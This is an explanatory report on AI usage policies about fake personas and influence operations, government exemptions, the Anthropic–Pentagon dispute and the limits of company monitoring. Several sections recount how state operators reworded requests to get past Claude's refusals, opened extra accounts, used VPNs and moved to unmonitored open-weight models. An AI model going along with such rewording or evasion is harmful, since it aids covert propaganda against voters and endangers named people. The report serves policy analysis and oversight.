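States could also get around the system. A government that issues credentials could create false ones for its own operators, and a contractor could pay real people for theirs. Credentials would be most useful against cheap networks, such as the 10,000 accounts that IntelEye says it bought. They would have done little to stop the Ervin B. Hoskins persona, whose operators needed only a few accounts and an editor willing to print his column.

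## What do AI companies' rules forbid, and do they bind governments?

An ordinary customer who used Claude or ChatGPT to invent a columnist like Ervin B. Hoskins would break Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules. A government agency might not, because agencies can negotiate their own terms. Operators who download an open-weight model may not be bound by any such rule.

### The published rules

| Rules and version | Fake personas and influence operations | Duty to disclose AI | Exceptions for governments |
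|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Explicit ban | Yes, for chatbots and agents that deal with the public | By contract, at Anthropic's discretion |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | General bans on deceit and impersonation | No general duty | Case by case, after review |
| Google, December 2024 | General bans on deceptive impersonation and misleading claims | Users may not pass off AI output as purely human work to deceive | Possible where public benefit outweighs harm |
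| Meta's Llama 4, April 2025 | Bans on disinformation and fake engagement | Users may not present output as human-made | Separate permission for US national security work |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | No rule | No rule | None needed |

Anthropic has the most specific rules. Its *Usage Policy* bans fake personas, accounts and media outlets that mislead people about "their origin or attribution", how many people hold a view, or whether they are talking to a human. Customers may not hide who sponsors a message meant to sway public opinion, or plant material under false authorship for search engines and chatbots to pick up. They also may not build or sell tools for such campaigns, so the Turkish company's platform in Malaysia would break the rules even if nobody bought it. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, this version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026.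 Anthropic's separate rules for AI agents also forbid customers to automate influence operations.

Anthropic's June 2024 policy banned fake personas created "without consent or legal right", so a government could have argued that its own laws gave it the right. The current text has no such qualifier. However, Anthropic has relaxed its rules on open political speech. The 2024 policy banned promoting any candidate, party or issue, and Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed this ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters.

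OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", along with political campaigning and election interference, but don't mention influence operations or fake personas. OpenAI evidently thinks these bans cover covert influence operations, since it included them among the abuses in its reports on networks that had broken its policies.

Broad wording lets OpenAI act against a new tactic without rewriting its rules, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell when ghostwriting counts as deceit. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* allow ChatGPT to help draft a speech that a person will deliver. A request to polish a witness's testimony could look the same whether the witness or a foreign ministry wrote the first draft. OpenAI once had a blunter rule. In February 2021, it clarified that customers could not build tools for generating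 tweets and Instagram posts.

Google's December 2024 policy also relies on general bans on deception. In 2025, xAI's acceptable use policy was much shorter, with general bans on fraud and spam but nothing specific on influence operations.

Meta attaches its rules to the licence for its downloadable Llama models. The Llama 3 licence banned creating disinformation, but this doesn't seem to have stopped CopyCop's operators from building on that model.

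The main Chinese developers mostly don't apply such rules to their open-weight models. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba released most of its Qwen2.5 models under Apache 2.0. Both are standard software licences that allow any use, provided that anyone who redistributes the material keeps the legal notices. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with one added condition, which requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. The Chinese police teams that reportedly experimented with R1 and Qwen2.5 could therefore have created any number of fake personas without breaking most of these licences.

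### Terms for government agencies

In 2024 Anthropic wrote exceptions to its rules for a few selected government agencies. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* says the agencies could use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, including identifying covert influence campaigns. The bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design, censorship and malicious hacking still applied, so the agencies could not use Claude to run networks of fake personas, though they could use it to detect them.

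Those terms later became looser. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy that applied to Pentagon users by January 2026 permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court's description does not make clear whether the policy still banned disinformation campaigns.

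Anthropic's current policy allows it to "tailor use restrictions" for certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the tailored terms, so outsiders cannot tell which agencies, if any, may create fake personas.

OpenAI requires customers to get its approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement work. Its July 2026 principles for such partnerships list three uses it will not support: mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and evasion of the law or oversight. Influence operations are not on the list. A government that used fake personas to subvert its own elections might fall under the third item, which covers attempts to circumvent elections. A campaign aimed at foreigners would be harder to exclude, because the principles explicitly leave room for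 intelligence and offensive military operations.

OpenAI expects its decisions on individual requests to build up into a kind of case law. It promises to share these precedents within the company, subject to secrecy rules, but not with the public.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon was discussing a new deployment of Claude on a military platform, and it told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

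The Pentagon mainly argued that the law and elected leaders should decide how the military uses its tools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, also argued that a hostile supplier might disable or alter its model during an operation. He said Anthropic had suggested that the military could phone the company for permission when it needed an exception.

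Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Anthropic formally refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a "supply-chain risk". Military contractors would also have to stop doing business with it.

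Courts have since reached different conclusions about these measures:

- On 27 August the California district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and that Anthropic had no means of altering a model once the military had deployed it. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a separate exclusion under a 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in Claude.

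On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. After the August ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Even a complete victory for Anthropic might not bring Claude back to the Pentagon, which had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers by June, according to MeriTalk.

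Influence operations do not appear in the California court's account of the negotiations. In a January essay, Amodei had treated mass propaganda by democracies against their own people as a red line, alongside mass surveillance. But propaganda was not one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to permit. If the Pentagon's contract still banned disinformation campaigns at that point, Anthropic was apparently willing to give up that ban.

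OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon just as Anthropic's talks collapsed. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and updated on 2 March, the deal allows "all lawful purposes" and sets three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. None of these limits would stop a military unit from creating a fake Yemeni journalist persona, if US law permits it.

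OpenAI also said Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement. Special Operations Command, which wants AI agents for online influence campaigns, is not an intelligence agency, so that assurance may not cover it.

### What a company can see on a classified network

Once Anthropic had supplied Claude for the Pentagon's systems, it could not read the military's prompts, change the deployed model or shut it down. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitoring software cannot block anything. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which was a promise in a contract. If a unit had used Claude to run fake personas, Anthropic could not have issued a takedown report unless somebody told the company.

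The model's training is the remaining technical safeguard, since a model can refuse a request even when nobody is monitoring its use. But agencies can obtain versions that refuse less, because a supplier can adjust refusals for a government customer. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, though it had legitimate reasons for asking. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

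OpenAI says it has kept more control. Its Pentagon deployment runs only in the cloud, and OpenAI itself operates and updates the classifiers (programs that check requests and answers). OpenAI staff with security clearance work with the government and monitor the system. OpenAI argues that this lets it independently verify compliance with its red lines.

That is an advantage over a contract alone, but it may not help with influence operations. A classifier detects only what its developers built it to detect, and none of the agreed red lines concerns fake personas. Employees with clearance who noticed a secret campaign could object inside the company or to the government, but they could not legally publish what they had seen. The Intercept (2026) also pointed out that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, so the public could not verify its claims. OpenAI accepts in its July principles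 that its view of highly sensitive deployments "may appropriately be limited".

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest disclosure rules. Its transparency duties, in Article 50, began to apply on 2 August 2026, with some extra time for AI generators already on the market to add machine-readable marks to their output. Four of the duties matter here:

- Developers must design systems that talk directly to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
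- Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial.
- Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.
- Anyone who publishes AI text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

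An automated account that argued with voters on X would clearly fall under the first duty. The Hoskins columns might be exempt from the fourth, because people worked on them and real editors chose to publish them. None of these duties requires anyone to reveal which government is behind a message. An operator could comply by disclosing that a persona was AI while hiding that it was run for a foreign ministry.

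The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private contractor runs them. A marketing firm would struggle to claim this exclusion for a system it used both to promote a president and to advertise consumer products, and promoting a ruling party is hard to describe as national security. The Act's duty to tell people they are talking to AI also has an exception for systems that the law authorises for investigating crime, so it might not stop European police from using a product like Overwatch.

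American law mainly restricts which audiences the government may target. Congress has barred the Defense Department from spending money on propaganda inside the United States without specific authorisation. A separate law forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. The often-cited Smith-Mundt Act restricts the State Department and the government's international broadcasters, not the military.

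Foreign audiences have much less protection. A covert action normally needs the president's written approval and a report to the congressional intelligence committees, but "traditional military activities" are exempt. In a defence law passed in 2019, Congress affirmed that the military may conduct secret operations to influence foreign audiences and classed them as traditional military activities. The Pentagon must report on them regularly to congressional committees, but not to the public. A contract that permits "all lawful purposes" would therefore probably permit many fake foreign personas, unless another clause forbids them.

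### Which breaches could stay hidden?

A government that breaks the rules through an ordinary ChatGPT or Claude account leaves a record that the company can search, though the company may not find the violation. If it runs a downloaded Llama model instead, it can break Meta's licence without leaving Meta a record. DeepSeek-R1 comes with no ban on fake personas.

Breaches on classified networks are nearly as easy to hide from the public. Anthropic would not see them, and OpenAI might see them but not be free to disclose them. Congressional committees and inspectors general, who investigate misconduct within US agencies, could discover breaches if they asked the right questions, so they are a more realistic check on those agencies than the companies are.

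Before regulators could enforce the EU's disclosure duties, they would have to notice that a persona was artificial and find out who ran it. The detection results show that neither is easy. The Act allows fines for breaking these duties of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Such fines might worry a contractor based in the EU, but a foreign intelligence service could ignore them. Each EU country also decides whether its own public bodies can be fined.

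The American ban on domestic propaganda has a different weakness in that it depends heavily on intent. Posts aimed at foreigners also reach Americans, so investigators would need documents showing whom the operators meant to influence, and those documents are likely to be secret. Personas that only posted and replied would also leave no advertising record like the one that helped link the Pentagon's newer websites to a contractor.

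## Does monitoring by AI companies stop state operators?

Monitoring by AI companies has cut some operations short and exposed others, but there is little evidence that it has made a state give up. Operators have reworded requests that a model refused, opened new accounts, and moved to other companies' models.

An AI company's model can refuse a request, and its software can flag an account for review. Investigators can then work out what the account is for and who runs it. The company can ban the operators and pass identifying details to other companies.

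### Refusals

A model is most likely to refuse a request whose purpose is plain. The Chinese-speaking operator recruiting informants in Syria asked Claude for fake personas on a large scale and for help with covert interrogation. Anthropic reports that Claude declined several of these requests but still drafted and translated the recruitment messages.

Rewording sometimes gets an operator past a refusal. In the Central African Republic, Claude objected to the political weighting in a scheme for scoring a radio station's staff. The operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept scoring. The Turkish company's user in Malaysia similarly changed the wording after Claude objected to language that openly evoked a psychological operation.

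Even a refusal that changes the output may not protect anyone. When Claude refused to name real Central Africans as militants, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Anthropic does not say whether the new version still named these people, and their safety depended on that.

Models also give partial answers. One of the Chinese groups that OpenAI banned in June 2026 asked ChatGPT to propose a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out warnings. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but suggested no way of collecting it, which was the most sensitive part of the request. A developer could still have found the rest useful.

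A refusal also does nothing to stop an operator who can manage without the model, as the Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister showed.

Most requests from state operators give a model no clear reason to refuse. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. A model that refused all of them would be useless to ordinary customers.

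### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour because single requests are so ambiguous. Anthropic has trained its systems to detect signs that someone is planning a campaign, choosing its targets or writing its material. Neither company has published error rates for this monitoring, so outsiders cannot tell how many operators it misses or how many ordinary customers it flags.

The Bangladeshi case shows why patterns of use help companies detect operators. The operator's program, "fake_news_3.py", always requested 15 headlines, 3 invented stories and 15 image prompts. One fake headline could be satire or a writing exercise. But Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which is about 100 identical requests, and few innocent users would make those.

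A refusal does not necessarily lead to a quick ban. The user associated with Chinese law enforcement still had access to ChatGPT about two weeks after it refused to help plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI has not said why. Perhaps nobody had reviewed the refusal, or investigators may have been watching the account. If OpenAI had banned the user immediately, it would not have seen the status report that revealed the campaign's hashtag.

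Investigators also check public sources. After a lead from Meta, OpenAI examined a user, probably in Russia, who was writing articles about African politics. Many appeared under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of Godsin in the university's library or Norway's national research archive. The byline photograph also appeared on an old profile of a law student in St Petersburg. OpenAI found the byline on 53 articles, some on mainstream African news sites, whose editors could have made the same checks.

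In that case, OpenAI banned the user's account and Meta banned the Facebook Pages that had posted the content, and neither company could have done both. Anthropic likewise cannot remove a post from X or a video from YouTube, so it shares what it finds.

Companies also warn each other about operators who move from one company's models to another's, as OpenAI did when it tipped off Anthropic about Kenya. Cooperation was slower with a group that OpenAI banned in 2024 and called "A2Z". OpenAI linked the group to an operation on Claude only after Anthropic published a report on that operation in 2025. Publishing the report helped OpenAI make the connection, but OpenAI's ban had not kept the group from using another company's model.

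### What monitoring has achieved

Monitoring works best when a company stops an operation before the public sees it. Anthropic banned the user linked to S2T, the surveillance vendor, while the project was still a pilot and its fake accounts were apparently unused. In Malaysia, the Turkish company's YouTube channel had posted only one video when Anthropic described the case.

Anthropic also says it disrupted LKM, the French agency, before its network could build a genuine audience. This is limited evidence that the ban kept the network small, because most fake accounts fail to find an audience even if nobody bans them. The 50 personas that praised the United Arab Emirates, for example, drew few views even while they were free to operate. We would need to know how an operation would have grown without a ban before crediting the ban with keeping it small.

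It is easier to show that monitoring exposes operations than that it stops them. The operators of the International Burke Institute had been building it as a front for well over a year, but they exposed it by using ChatGPT to write promotional posts that they could have written themselves. The posts led OpenAI to the rest of the operation, including related Telegram channels that generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, far more than the institute's own accounts.

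Being named probably hurts some operators more than others. A contractor such as LKM has a business name to protect and clients who pay for secrecy. Officials at an Iranian propaganda institution don't have to win clients, and their superiors already know what they do. Exposure also doesn't always close a front. The Burke Institute was back within about ten weeks of OpenAI's report.

### Operators who came back

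The Russian-origin operation "Stop News", which OpenAI first exposed in October 2024, is the best-documented case of operators returning. By January 2025, its TikTok account was showing an AI-generated newsreader who praised Russia, apparently made with another company's tools. The operators also regained access to ChatGPT and used it to write video scripts and translate them into French. In the most elaborate cases, they had ChatGPT split a script into two-sentence pieces and write a video prompt for each, apparently for use in another company's model.

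Exposure changed how the operators worked. Viginum, the French agency, found that their use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta published their reports. But the operators moved into video, so the change may not have hindered them much.

OpenAI also lowered the operation's Breakout Scale rating from three to two because the original rating relied on apparent partnerships with British websites that later research showed were probably fictional. The research also showed that the operators had exploited technical flaws to put their material on the sites without the administrators' knowledge. The lower rating did not reflect any reduction in reach caused by the ban.

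The Bangladeshi operator used 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection, and a state contractor could do the same. Anthropic expects the operator to try again, and has built detection around the pattern of requests rather than the accounts. The operator also wrote a script to schedule YouTube videos at least a month ahead. Some may have appeared after the ban unless YouTube removed them.

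Facebook's bans have had similar limits. The user who wrote as Manuel Godsin referred to Pages aimed at Zambia and Namibia that Facebook had already removed, while newer Pages covered South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. The user also asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini, and so would still have had another AI tool after losing access to ChatGPT.

Blocking whole countries hasn't kept operators out either. Russian and Chinese groups used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, and Antoniuk reports that the Iranians behind the invented columnists did too. A block may deter casual users, but state employees have the time and budget to get around it.

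Several operations were active in public for months before a company announced action. Companies rarely give the date of a ban, but the dates they do publish set some limits:

| Operation | Early public sign | When the company acted | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKM's news sites | Near-identical articles on 11 September 2025 | December 2025 or later | At least 11 weeks |
| Sputnik Moldova's former editor | False claims before the election of 28 September 2025 | December 2025 or later | At least 9 weeks |
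| Malaysia Pulse | Site registered on 10 May 2026 | By the end of August 2026 | At most 16 weeks |
| Iran's invented columnists | First known article in July 2025 | By 8 October 2026 | At most 15 months |
| International Burke Institute | Site registered in February 2025 | By 25 August 2026 | At most 19 months |

Outsiders can't tell from these gaps how long each company took to notice the misuse, because they don't know when the operators began using its model. The Burke Institute's operators, for example, may have registered the site long before they started using ChatGPT.

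The Moldovan case is the most troubling, because Anthropic acted at least two months after the vote. Anthropic does not say whether Claude helped with the false claims about the president. If Claude did, the ban came too late for the voters who saw them. LKM's network had also published thousands of articles before Anthropic imposed a ban that it calls early.

### Do open-weight models make bans pointless?

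The most serious objection to relying on bans is that a state can download an open-weight model and use it unmonitored. These models are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

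*How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, puts open models roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, because a model can pick up the answers to public questions during training.

Even ten months would matter only if influence operations needed the best model available, and most of the known ones did not. The influence operators in Anthropic's September report used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used its most capable lines, Fable and Mythos. Price or restricted access may explain some of that, but the models they used were evidently good enough for news articles, staff contracts and fake testimony. DCWeekly's AI-assisted articles also remained convincing to readers, and open-weight models have long since surpassed the 2023 models used to produce them.

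Better writing also does little for an account with few followers. When OpenAI banned users linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, the network lost a writing tool but kept its audience. One of the banned users had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

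Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive automated tasks. Writing tweets in batches of 50 is one such task. A stronger model should help more with holding long live conversations or running many accounts unsupervised, but the agent-run campaigns of 2026 reportedly did the latter with open-weight Chinese models.

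State operators kept using ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that it could not tell why two Chinese groups had chosen American models over Chinese ones. One likely reason is that staff choose their own tools. In October 2025 OpenAI said that misuse by accounts apparently linked to Chinese government entities looked "individual rather than institutional". The user associated with Chinese law enforcement edited reports in ChatGPT, although the reports described teams that ran their own models. A hosted model also requires no hardware or technical skill, and a user who loses an account can try to open another.

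The published cases also make states look more reliant on hosted models than they are, because they mostly leave out operators who run their own models, such as those behind CopyCop.

Bans can still be useful even though no AI company can stop a government from generating fake people. Stop News returned to ChatGPT when free alternatives existed, so its operators must have valued access. Each return also gave investigators another chance to read the operators' instructions and learn what else they were doing.

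If companies enforce their rules more strictly, the most careful operators may move to models that nobody monitors, where investigators can't see them. Nobody knows how often this has happened. A2Z is known to have used another hosted model, where a second company could detect it, but no company would have been able to detect a move to a private server.

### Figures that would settle the question

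The first useful figure is time to detection, the period between an operator's first prohibited request and the ban. Companies should be able to work out both dates from their records. They could publish the median and the slowest cases, along with how much material the operators produced before the ban. Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to publish this for influence operations.

AI companies don't appear to publish the share of banned operators who return. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, including some involved in scams and hacking. A company could reach a high total by banning the same operators repeatedly, so this figure doesn't measure whether bans stop them. Any published return rate would also be a minimum, because a company can count only the returns it notices.

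Companies could estimate how many operators they miss by comparing lists, much as biologists estimate an animal population by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If one company catches n₁ operators, another catches n₂, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is:

n₁n₂ / m

Suppose one company catches 40 operators and the other catches 30, and 10 operators are caught by both. The estimated total is 120. Together the companies have caught 60 different operators, so they have missed about half. The method assumes that all the operators use both services and that the companies find them independently. Tips such as OpenAI's warning about Kenya increase the overlap, which makes the estimated total too low. The companies would therefore have to leave out cases that began with a tip.

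The third figure is an operation's output after a ban. Where the websites and accounts are public, outsiders could measure this by counting articles and posts for several months before and after the ban. They would also need to track similar operations that weren't banned, since output often falls after an election anyway. Viginum's finding about Stop News comes closest to this measurement, but it covers only one kind of content in one operation. OpenAI's follow-up on the same operation gave followers, likes and views but didn't compare how much the operation published before and after the ban.

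Companies have good reasons to keep their detection methods secret, but publishing average detection times and return rates would reveal little to operators, because they already know when they opened their accounts and when they lost them.
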